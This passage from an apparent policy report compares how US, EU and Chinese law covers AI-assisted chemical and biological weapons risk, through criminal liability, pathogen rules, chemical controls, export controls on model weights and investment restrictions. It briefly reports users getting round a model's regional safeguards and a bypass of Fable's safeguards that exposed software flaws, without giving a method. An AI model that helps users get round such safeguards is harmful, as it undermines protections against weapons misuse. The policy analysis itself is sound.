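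A developer whose chatbot answers a stranger's question normally has neither the intent nor the knowledge these laws require. But the company would be in a much weaker position if its staff read a flagged conversation, realised that the user was planning an attack and let the chatbot carry on. Refusing to look wouldn't reliably protect the company either, since courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

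Florida is testing how far this reasoning can go with a criminal investigation into OpenAI over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Its attorney general alleges that ChatGPT gave the suspect information about weapons, timing and location. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, describe the investigation as one of the first public attempts by an American state to explore criminal liability for an AI developer over a violent act. The state has asked for OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on threats of harm, apparently to find out what the company knew. Florida has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), in a civil case, which does not require proof of criminal intent.

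Some crimes require only recklessness, meaning that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Indiana prosecuted Ford on this basis after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. In a similar case against an AI developer, a system card reporting that the developer's own tests found dangerous biological capabilities would be evidence that it knew of the risk, although a card that also described strong safeguards would make the developer look less reckless.

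Some laws in other countries have a lower threshold for criminal liability. Germany's War Weapons Control Act punishes people who promote the development of chemical or biological weapons even if they were only grossly careless. China makes it a crime to give technical support to someone while knowing that they are using information networks to commit crimes, even if the person giving support does not want the crime to succeed. Neither law seems to have been written with AI models in mind, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply them to a developer. In all three jurisdictions, criminal law gives developers a reason to cut off users they know to be dangerous, but very little reason to test a model before release.

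### Lists of agents and rules about consequences

The select agent programme is the strictest American law on pathogens. Laboratories must register before they hold any agent on an official list, and anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the United States has no overall biosafety law backed by enforceable penalties, and the programme is a partial exception. The programme also applies to privately funded laboratories, unlike most federal research policies.

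The health department's part of the list, in the eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, has 36 entries. It also covers genetically modified versions of them, and DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* confirms that this includes complete synthetic genomes, so a laboratory that assembles one may hold a select agent before it has made any virus. One entry, for a family of toxins, uses a sequence pattern with some variable positions, so it covers variants that nobody has named.

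A list is easy to apply because a laboratory can check its agents against it, and a prosecutor doesn't need to argue about how dangerous a listed agent is. But a virus or toxin that an AI model designed from scratch would not be on the list, however harmful it was. If the model started from a listed toxin and changed most of it, experts could disagree about whether the result was still a modified version of that toxin.

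The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, defines restricted research by its possible effects and replaces earlier policies that relied on lists. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven ways include making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. The definition of a biological agent includes engineered and synthetic ones, so the policy can apply to agents no one has seen before.

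Researchers must declare in writing whether their project fits the definition, and their institution must check the answer. If it is unclear whether the project fits, a committee of at least five experts at the institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no problem. An institution can lose its federal funding for a breach, as under the DNA screening policy.

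Suppose a model designs a virus unlike any on the select agent list, and a laboratory wants to make it. A university team with a federal grant would have to predict what the virus might do and seek review if it could become more dangerous in one of the seven ways. A private company without federal money could go ahead, since the policy only "strongly encourages" such institutions to set up similar oversight, though refusing to do so could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. A university that receives federal money must also look at its privately funded projects and report risky ones every year, but the funding ban doesn't stop those projects. According to the policy, a complete ban would need a new statute.

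The weakness of a rule based on consequences is that someone has to predict them. The policy's test is whether relevant experts would expect a harmful outcome with more than trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts can judge this fairly well for a small change to a familiar virus. They have much less evidence for judging a computer-generated sequence that has no close relative, and the researchers applying for the grant make the first assessment. The two approaches work best together, with a list for known agents and a review for everything else. The United States now has both, but only the list binds private laboratories.

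Both kinds of rule also depend on officials recognising what they find, and an unlabelled tube of engineered DNA may look like any other laboratory sample. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

### European and Chinese laboratories

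EU law on laboratories grew out of efforts to protect workers and the environment. Directive 2000/54/EC, on biological agents at work, defines four risk groups and includes a long list of agents classified by group. If an agent is not on the list, the employer must assess it against the group criteria. Employers must notify the authorities before they first use agents from the three higher-risk groups.

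Directive 2009/41/EC, on genetically modified micro-organisms, relies even less on names. The user assesses the possible harm and places the work in one of four classes, and work in the two highest classes cannot begin without the authorities' consent. A laboratory in Munich that wanted to make the virus in the example would have to go through this assessment even if a private investor was paying. The EU therefore covers private laboratories more broadly than the American policy does, but both approaches depend on predicting consequences, which is difficult.

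Both directives mainly cover accidents, with rules for containing microbes in a laboratory, and barely address the risk that staff might steal them. Member states' own rules on theft vary. Denmark has required licences for sensitive biological materials under a 2008 law, and France requires authorisation for dangerous microbes and toxins. The proposed Biotech Act would add EU-wide biosecurity rules, though mostly for products such as synthetic DNA.

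China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers disease control, laboratories and biological weapons in a single statute. It grades biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, farming or the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval or file a record with the authorities. Those who do prohibited work can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or more if they made a large profit, regardless of who funded the work.

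The law grades projects by their consequences, so a new virus can fall under it. It also bars individuals from buying or possessing the equipment and biological agents on an official control list, and separate rules for pathogen laboratories sort microbes into four categories. The law's main strength is its breadth, but its effect on a particular design depends on more detailed rules and on the officials who grade the project.

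### Work done only on a computer

The American policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including work that develops models or uses them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify the agent. A federally funded team could therefore train a model to predict which mutations help a virus spread, as long as it didn't propose to make the virus.

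The older policy was no stricter, since the U.S. Government dealt with computational work in 2024 through voluntary guidance. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the new policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology and leaves funding for such research in place. There are good reasons for caution about regulating this work, since a file can't infect anyone, many designs don't work, and scientists use the same methods to develop vaccines. But specialised biological models already fall outside most AI rules because they are small or narrow, and the biology rules now exclude them because they are software.

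The select agent programme and the two EU directives have the same limit, because they regulate physical agents and the people who handle them. China's Biosecurity Law may go further, because its definition of biotechnology research includes work to understand, modify or synthesise organisms by scientific and engineering methods. Designing a virus on a computer could plausibly count, but no published case appears to have settled the point.

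Criminal law is the clearest exception. The American offences cover developing a weapon as well as attempts and conspiracies, and the EU directive expressly includes research. Someone who designed a nerve agent on a laptop to kill people could be guilty of a crime, depending on how far the plan had gone. Someone who made the same design out of curiosity, or for a conference on the dangers of AI, would probably break none of these laws.

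### Toxic chemicals

The United States, China and the EU's member states each have their own rules to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. American companies that make or use chemicals on the convention's schedules above set amounts must report to the Commerce Department and accept inspections. China's regulations on controlled chemicals, first issued in 1995, divide them into four categories, from substances that can serve as weapons to a broad class of ordinary organic chemicals. Producers of the most sensitive chemicals need official permission.

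These systems were designed to find a weapons programme hidden in the chemical industry, so they cover particular substances and large volumes. The convention generally requires declarations for unscheduled organic chemicals only when a site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of certain compounds. A small batch of a new poison would be too small to trigger a declaration on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on AI risk, correctly notes that most of the new compounds in the 2022 toxic-molecule experiment, and their key precursors, were on no government watch-list. However, it overstates the result by calling these untested predictions chemical weapons.

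General chemical law does little to close the gap. The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register most substances they make or import, but only from one tonne a year. The Seveso III directive requires sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. The EU controls private purchases of explosives ingredients more closely, and sellers of certain ingredients must check their customers and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. China has similar controls on poisons. Its rules on hazardous chemicals require buyers of highly toxic chemicals to have a permit or licence, and private individuals generally can't buy them, apart from pesticides.

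The United States, by contrast, has loosened its controls on chemical sites. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to protect about 300 chemicals that someone could steal, release or turn into a weapon. About 3,200 sites were in the programme, and their staff had to pass a check against the government's terrorist watch-list. Congress let the legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had not restored it by the end of 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could still offer voluntary advice, but it could no longer order a site to improve its security or inspect it without the owner's consent.

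AI has little effect on what such a programme would cover, because familiar chemicals are dangerous if stolen, even without any new design. Restoring it would still be one of the more useful steps Congress could take, since a person who gets good chemical advice from a chatbot also needs materials.

### Is there a chemical version of DNA screening?

No law in the United States, the EU or China appears to require custom chemical manufacturers to screen every order for possible weapons use. They must follow the rules on scheduled chemicals, illegal drugs and exports, and many check their customers for commercial reasons. They have no well-known counterpart to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

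Manufacturers could in principle screen orders with software, since they have to know the structure of the molecule they are making. The software could compare that structure with the convention's schedules, some of which describe whole families of compounds. New poisons would be harder to catch because the software would have to predict toxicity, and many medicines and pesticides would set off false alarms because they are toxic by design. A buyer might also order a harmless-looking ingredient and do the last steps elsewhere.

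Governments could therefore start with customer checks like those in DNA screening and require companies to report suspicious requests, as EU law does for explosives ingredients. The checks would take up small manufacturers' time. There is also less evidence that AI helps with chemical weapons than with biological ones, so light requirements are easier to defend than a full certification scheme.

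| Situation | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Making a weapon in order to harm people** | Covered | Covered by national law, with an EU minimum for terrorism | Covered |
| **Releasing an AI model that someone else misuses** | Mostly missed without intent or knowledge | Mostly missed, with some wider national offences | Mostly missed, though knowing support may be a crime |
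| **Holding a listed pathogen** | Covered by select agent registration | Covered by safety rules, with uneven national security rules | Covered by laboratory rules |
| **Making a dangerous new virus for research** | Partly covered, mainly through federal funding | Covered by risk assessment and consent | Covered by risk grading, depending on the detailed rules |
| **Designing a virus only on a computer, without criminal intent** | Missed, unless federal money supports work with a foreign entity of concern | Missed | Possibly covered by the Biosecurity Law |
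| **Ordering a new toxic chemical from a custom manufacturer** | Missed unless another control applies | Missed unless another control applies | Partly covered if the chemical falls into a controlled or highly toxic category |
| **Protecting chemical sites against theft** | Mostly missed since the federal programme lapsed in 2023 | Partly covered, as EU law concentrates on accidents | Partly covered by rules on hazardous chemicals |

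## Do export controls reach AI models and their outputs?

Export controls apply when a pathogen, a machine or know-how leaves the country. They cover many of the physical things someone would need to make a weapon, whether or not an AI model designed the weapon. But no current export list in the United States, the European Union or China appears to include the trained parameters of an AI model, and American controls don't apply to a model that anyone can download.

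### How an export control works

When a company applies for an export licence, officials consider the item, the destination, the buyer and the stated use, then approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions. The lists of controlled items include goods, software and "technology", which in export law means the information needed to develop, produce or sometimes use a listed item. An engineer who emails unpublished production instructions for a listed toxin to someone abroad has exported technology.

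*Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* (2024) contains the American catch-all control for unlisted items. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most export controls. Exporters need a licence for any item under BIS's jurisdiction if they know that someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. For example, a company that sells ordinary glassware needs a licence once it learns that its foreign customer is making a nerve agent.

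### The Australia Group

Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls but doesn't list the items to control. For chemical and biological items, most exporting countries take their lists from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of governments. Australia convened the group's first meeting in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran (Wong, 2025, *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*). The group has grown from 15 members to 42 countries and the EU, and its newest member, India, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). The United States and every EU state belong to it, but China does not.

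The members of the Australia Group agree on common lists of chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as reactors and fermenters. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Many countries outside the group also use the lists, and Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025.

Australia Group members discussed controls on intangible technology transfers and the benefits and risks of AI at their June 2026 meeting (Australia Group, 2026). They also updated the group's lists, but the chair's statement announced no control on AI models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* calls for the group to prioritise its work on AI. If the group added certain models to its lists, the United States and the European Union would probably write the control into their own laws, because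 both already follow the lists. China would have to decide separately whether to copy it.

### Pathogens, precursors and know-how

In the United States, the **Export Administration Regulations** (EAR) require a licence to export listed pathogens and toxins, and the genetic material specific to them, to any country, including Canada. According to vLex's *Export administration regulations*, BIS requires a licence for equipment and related technology on the Australia Group lists, and for most precursors, unless the destination is a member of the group. The equipment list includes some automated DNA synthesizers and the software that lets them build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. That software is the closest item on the list to a biological design tool. In January 2025 BIS also added certain cell-sorting and protein-analysis machines, partly because their data can help train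 biological AI models.

Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A laboratory in Boston might therefore need a licence to teach a foreign employee an unpublished production method.

**EU Regulation 2021/821** applies directly in all member states, and its main list contains the Australia Group's items under numbers much like the American ones. National authorities issue the licences, and most trade within the EU doesn't need one. Exporting includes emailing technology out of the EU, describing it over the telephone to someone abroad or making it available to them electronically. Under the European catch-all, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities say it may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who finds this out independently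 must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A member state can also control extra items for public security, so France or Germany could require licences for a biological model without waiting for the rest of the EU.

**China's Export Control Law** took effect in December 2020. The State Council's regulations on dual-use items took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced separate rules on biological, chemical, nuclear and missile items. The Commerce Ministry now keeps a single list of controlled pathogens, toxins, precursors, equipment and related technology. China is not a member of the Australia Group, but much of its list resembles the group's. The law covers services as well as goods and technology, and it applies when a Chinese person or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner. Its catch-all provision for unlisted items covers weapons of mass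 destruction, terrorism and threats to China's national security.

### Published information and basic research

Without an exemption for published work, export rules would make every journal article a licensing problem, because anyone in the world can read it. The American exemption, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, places unclassified technology or software outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists libraries, open conferences and public websites among the ways to do this, and notes that fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, can also qualify.

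The wording matters greatly for AI because published software stops being an item under the EAR, so neither the list nor the catch-all for weapons applies to it. A separate rule still forbids Americans to give support, including services, that they know will help someone make these weapons.

The notes to the EU's export control list exempt information in the public domain, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and basic scientific research, defined as work with no primary practical aim. A Dutch case shows how narrow these exemptions can be. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a study on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one, partly because the work had a practical purpose. An appeal court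 set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. European scientists therefore can't be sure that the exemptions cover publishing sensitive research for the first time.

China's law contains no general exemption like the American one. Instead, the Commerce Ministry has put exemptions into individual notices. An October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

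### The 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put AI models on the American control list for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the BIS control, which applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It exempted models with published weights, and closed models trained with less compute than the published model that used the most. For most destinations, officials would refuse a licence by default. BIS did not believe that any model yet met the criteria.

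The rule also applied to foreign companies, because it covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed the US government's permission to transfer its own model to another company in China.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts date its repeal to the week of the announcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed it, including the control on weights,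 in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Would it have made weapons misuse less likely?

The rule was mainly meant to keep rival states, above all China, from building or obtaining the most advanced AI. When the Commerce Department announced it, the department said it also wanted to prevent misuse of AI, and listed the development of chemical or biological weapons first, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

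A licence requirement could have helped a little by discouraging companies from storing weights in poorly protected data centres abroad, where someone might steal a copy and strip out its safeguards. But thieves would have ignored the requirement, and a would-be poisoner can use a leading chatbot through a subscription, without needing its weights.

The criteria also suited biological models poorly. Even the largest version of ESM3, the protein model, was far below the threshold, and the rule exempted the downloadable version both because it was too small and because it was already published. The control would have achieved very little against terrorists. It would have been more useful against a hostile government with its own weapons programme and laboratories, because such a government could make better use of an unrestricted copy.

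### What replaced it

BIS has not issued another general control on weights. When it stopped enforcing the old rule in May 2025, it published a policy statement that links AI training to weapons of mass destruction. Under this statement, supplying advanced chips to a data centre that trains models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries is a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trains a model which could support such uses risks being added to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

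The government went much further on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

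As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the letter had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a way round Fable's safeguards that let users find flaws in software. It called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A further letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

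The order's legal basis is doubtful. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the software stays where it is, but the letter treated remote use as an export. It also relied on a power over military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia, to justify a requirement that covered all foreigners worldwide. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

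Still, the episode matters for weapons risk, because the catch-all on chemical and biological weapons also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notifying a company. If testers found that a new model gave expert-level help with a pathogen, Commerce could try to restrict foreign access within a day. No federal official outside Commerce has comparable power over a model that a company wants to release. The power applies only to exports, so it wouldn't protect Americans from someone misusing the model at home unless the company again had to switch it off for everyone.

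The November 2026 rule controls hardware again. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. By a rough calculation, the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips could train the largest version of the biological model ESM3 in about six weeks, so the rule restricts rivals' chatbots far more than their biological models.

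### Four cases

Under American law, a developer that copies an unpublished model's weights to a data centre in another country would now need no licence unless BIS had demanded one or the developer knew of a weapons use. The weights of a model built to design listed toxins are arguably "technology" for producing them, but a general chatbot hardly fits that description. EU law gives much the same result, with national authorities in place of BIS, and transfers between member states would be unrestricted. A Chinese developer would face China's catch-all and would also have to check a separate catalogue of restricted technologies, which since 2020 has included some AI techniques, such as personalised content recommendation.

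When a laboratory posts open weights online, the United States treats this as publication. *Publicly Available*, from the SLAC national laboratory in California, confirms that posting something on a public website is enough. The EAR then no longer applies to the weights, and the laboratory needs no licence even if the model is unusually good at designing viruses. In the EU, posting weights where people outside the EU can download them counts as making them available abroad, but the weights aren't on the control list, so the laboratory would normally need no permission. If a specialised model did convey listed technology, the uncertainty from Fouchier's case would apply here too. Chinese law could in principle cover a public release through its catch-all, but Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of their best models, and there is no sign that the Commerce Ministry makes them apply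 for licences.

When a chatbot answers a foreign user's question about a listed toxin, most answers repeat published information, which the American and European rules exempt. But if an answer contains useful production details found in no public source, those details could be controlled technology. BIS's advice on remote access doesn't clearly settle whether they are, because the user receives information rather than the use of a program. American civil penalties don't require intent, so in theory a company could break the law through an answer that no employee saw. Giving the same answer to a foreign student in Chicago could be a deemed export.

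European law also covers electronic transfers of technology, but when a machine composes an answer on request, it is uncertain whether the developer or the user "decides" to send it. China's law is broad enough to include such answers, since it covers services and transfers to foreigners. No enforcement case in any of the three jurisdictions appears to have tested how these laws apply to such answers. Location filters wouldn't solve the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the people whose biological work Anthropic reported in September 2026 had got round safeguards meant to keep out users from certain regions. The report adds that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm.

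**A supplier ships DNA abroad.** Of the four cases, the lists plainly cover only this one. The American and European lists include genetic elements specific to a listed virus or encoding a listed toxin, even if a machine made them. The Chinese list also covers genetic material linked to the dangerous properties of listed organisms. A supplier in Boston needs a licence to send such a fragment to Toronto, and one in Munich needs a licence to send it to São Paulo, but usually not to Paris.

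Export law thus already requires screening that domestic rules don't. An American supplier may sell a stretch of viral DNA to a private customer in Ohio without checking it, but needs a licence to send the same DNA to Canada, so it has to compare foreign orders with the list. The gene for a newly designed toxin wouldn't be on the list, so only the catch-all could stop its export.

| | United States | European Union | China |
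|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed weights sent abroad** | Free unless the exporter knows of a weapons use or BIS requires a licence | Free unless the authorities require a licence | Catch-all applies, and some AI techniques are restricted |
| **Open weights posted online** | Outside the regulations | Normally free, but a first release of listed technology might need a licence | Apparently free in practice |
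| **Chatbot answer about a listed item** | Published facts are free, but new production details might need a licence | Much the same, but it is unclear who the exporter is | Possibly covered as technology or a service |
| **DNA shipped abroad** | Licence for listed sequences to any country | Licence for listed sequences sent outside the EU | Licence for listed genetic material |

### A proposal to restrict investment

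The United States may soon control investment as well as goods. In December 2025 Congress passed the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in certain technologies abroad. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists the covered countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government lasted, Venezuela.

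The act names five technology sectors, including AI, but not biotechnology. On 26 October 2026, the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology, using a power in the act to include further technologies that strengthen a rival's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. The proposal would require Americans to report some deals with foreign biotechnology companies and prohibit others. According to the National Law Review, the prohibited category would include work on export-controlled agents and toxins, DNA sequencing technology, automated laboratories and "certain computational or bioinformatics tools". Comments were due by 7 December.

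The proposed investment rule's prohibited category includes novel agents and toxins "capable of similar effects" to those already under export control. This wording is useful because an AI-designed toxin could meet the definition as soon as someone made it, while the export lists would need an amendment. Investors would find it as hard as laboratories do to predict what a new agent might do, but they could at least ask the company what it was trying to make.

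Most of the proposal concerns other subjects, including vaccines, medicines and biofuels. Pressure for it came largely from members of Congress who worry about Chinese competition. Two Republican committee chairs, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, wrote to the Treasury asking it to include biotechnology, according to Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow*. In August a Republican senator and a Democratic senator introduced a bill with a similar aim, which Bergeson and Hutton say also covers pharmaceutical licensing deals.

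The rule would be an indirect safeguard against weapons. It could stop an American fund from financing a Chinese start-up that designs proteins with AI, but the start-up could still find Chinese investors and release its model worldwide. The rule would not affect an American company that built the same tool at home.

### Should export controls cover models?

The case for applying export controls to AI models is strongest for closed, specialised ones. Export officials already require licences for unpublished instructions on producing a listed toxin. A private model that could work out those instructions deserves similar treatment, and the company holding it knows who receives a copy. BIS could also act quickly through its temporary category for sensitive technologies that don't yet have a permanent entry. Mondaq suggests that BIS could use this category to publish clear technical criteria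 for AI models, which would be fairer to developers than secret letters.

Compute is a poor guide to what specialised models can do, so such an entry would have to describe the model's function, for example designing variants of listed toxins. It might cover few models, because a control that kept the published-information exemption wouldn't apply to the many biological models that are already free to download.

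Removing that exemption for model weights would harm science much more. A researcher can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file, so requiring a licence for open weights would in practice ban their publication. Deemed-export rules could also prevent foreign students from working on the models in their own laboratories. In an earlier report, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government first collect better evidence on the risks of open weights. That advice is still sensible for large language models, because the laboratory evidence on uplift is so uncertain. But officials wouldn't need a large trial to see the danger of a model built specifically to make viruses more transmissible.

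Export controls are harder to enforce on AI models than on centrifuges or fermenters, because customs officers can't inspect a download and a recipient can make unlimited copies. One country's restrictions also achieve less when developers elsewhere publish their models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in May 2026 that one Chinese open-weight model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. In July it found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A foreigner who lost access to an American chatbot could soon run a similar one on a private server, without any filter.

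A delay of six to eight months could still be useful, for example by giving DNA suppliers time to improve their screening before a dangerous capability became freely available. But the government would have to use the time, and American screening rules don't take full effect until October 2027.

Free speech is mainly an American objection to export controls. In the 1990s the government required export licences for encryption software, including source code that academics wanted to publish. A federal appeal panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

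Model weights are less likely to get that protection. They are billions of numbers that people don't read, and a court could treat them more like a machine than a text. But researchers do study and modify them, and a chatbot's answers are plainly words. The government would have its best chance in court with a narrow rule on unpublished models that have a demonstrated use in weapons, and its worst with an unpublished letter requiring a licence for every capable model.

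Such a narrow rule would also be the easiest for the Australia Group to adopt, because it would extend controls that members already apply to toxins and pathogens. If members adopted it, a developer couldn't avoid the rule by moving its servers from California to Ireland. The rule still wouldn't cover China, whose companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models.

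## Why do the three jurisdictions regulate differently?

The AI rules differ mainly because each government set out to solve a different problem. European legislators were writing a product safety law, Chinese officials were controlling what the public can read, and the White House was thinking about national security. Each government could then make only the kinds of rule its legal powers allowed. Competition helps to explain why some rules disappeared or never became strict. Past attacks explain the older laws on pathogens much better than the newer ones on AI.

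Some of these explanations rest on documents, such as a statement by an official or a drafter. Others are inferences from timing and wording, because governments rarely explain why they did not make a rule. The best tests are changes over time within one government, because most other things stay the same when it drops one rule and tightens another. Comparisons between countries are weaker tests. The United States and China, for example, differ in so many ways that almost any of them could account for a difference in their laws.

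### What was each government trying to regulate?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American approach to technology market-driven, the European one rights-driven and the Chinese one state-led. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku work by the AI law researcher Xiaotong Sun, uses these labels but also reports the scholar Wenlong Li's objection that they hide conflicts within each jurisdiction. The labels are also a poor guide to weapons rules. Of the three jurisdictions, only the United States required developers to report biological test results in 2024, although the market-driven label suggests it would have placed the fewest duties on them.

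The history of the texts explains the differences better. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the EU's AI Act began as a product safety law, and the European Parliament then added fundamental rights despite pressure from the Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called regulation "an opportunity to express our values". Neither purpose leads naturally to rules on weapons, because product safety law starts from what a product is for, and fundamental rights law deals mostly with harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

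Legislators added weapons risks to the EU's AI Act late in its drafting. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, surprised them, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. In a recital explaining those rules, they named CBRN risks and credited "international approaches" with identifying them. Convergence Analysis' *AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Hazards* (2024) quotes the passage.

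The EU and China may have borrowed their description of the danger from the United States. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023. A few days later the EU, the United States and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, governments acknowledged that misuse of AI could cause catastrophic harm. The European recital also mentions lower barriers to entry, a central idea in Biden's order, and China's first AI safety framework shares some of the order's wording. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly that they copied the Americans, so this is an inference, but it would explain why three governments with such different aims describe the same danger in such similar terms.

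China's binding rules grew out of control over public content. Sheehan and Singer see politically sensitive content as the main driver, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. A guideline from ten government departments in April 2026 follows the same pattern. It tells AI organisations to set up ethics committees and links ethics review to algorithm filing. Some high-risk work also needs review by outside experts. Sun's examples of such work are systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make their own decisions where safety is critical, but not models that could help someone make a weapon.

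Chinese officials describe their aims more broadly. The 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to weighing development and security equally, and list national security among their purposes. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched three months later, calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. On this account, weapons are one part of a security problem that China wants to solve with other countries.

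The official and foreign accounts are compatible, because Chinese law treats political stability as part of national security. But a concern with public content, unlike a general concern for security, explains why companies must prepare test questions about age discrimination and none about nerve agents.

A concern with content doesn't explain the frameworks so well, since officials who cared only about content would have had little reason to write about weapons. Chinese developers' open-weight models had spread around the world by the time Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025. Their spread may have made China more concerned about weapons, but Framework 1.0 had already named the risk a year earlier. Sheehan and Singer say Framework 2.0 pays new attention to open models because they spread so rapidly, and treat its longer passage on weapons as part of a broader response to a year of advances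 in AI.

American federal action, by contrast, started with dangers such as weapons. Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could help non-experts make such weapons. Chun and colleagues count more than 100 tasks in the order, spread over more than 50 federal bodies. Several of those bodies, including the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, already worked on weapons threats, so officials who knew the subject took part from the beginning. The European Commission had no equivalent department, and the main author of China's AI rules was an internet regulator.

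### The Code of Practice as a test

The drafts of the EU's Code of Practice are a good test of how far European values shaped the weapons rules. Weapons are central in the drafts and fundamental rights are peripheral, which suggests that protecting those rights was not the main purpose.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that the second draft, from that December, divided the risks into two tiers. Companies had to assess those in the upper tier, which included nuclear risks and loss of oversight. The lower tier contained "additional risks for consideration", including risks to fundamental rights and public security. The third draft, from March 2025, renamed the lower tier "other types of risks for potential consideration".

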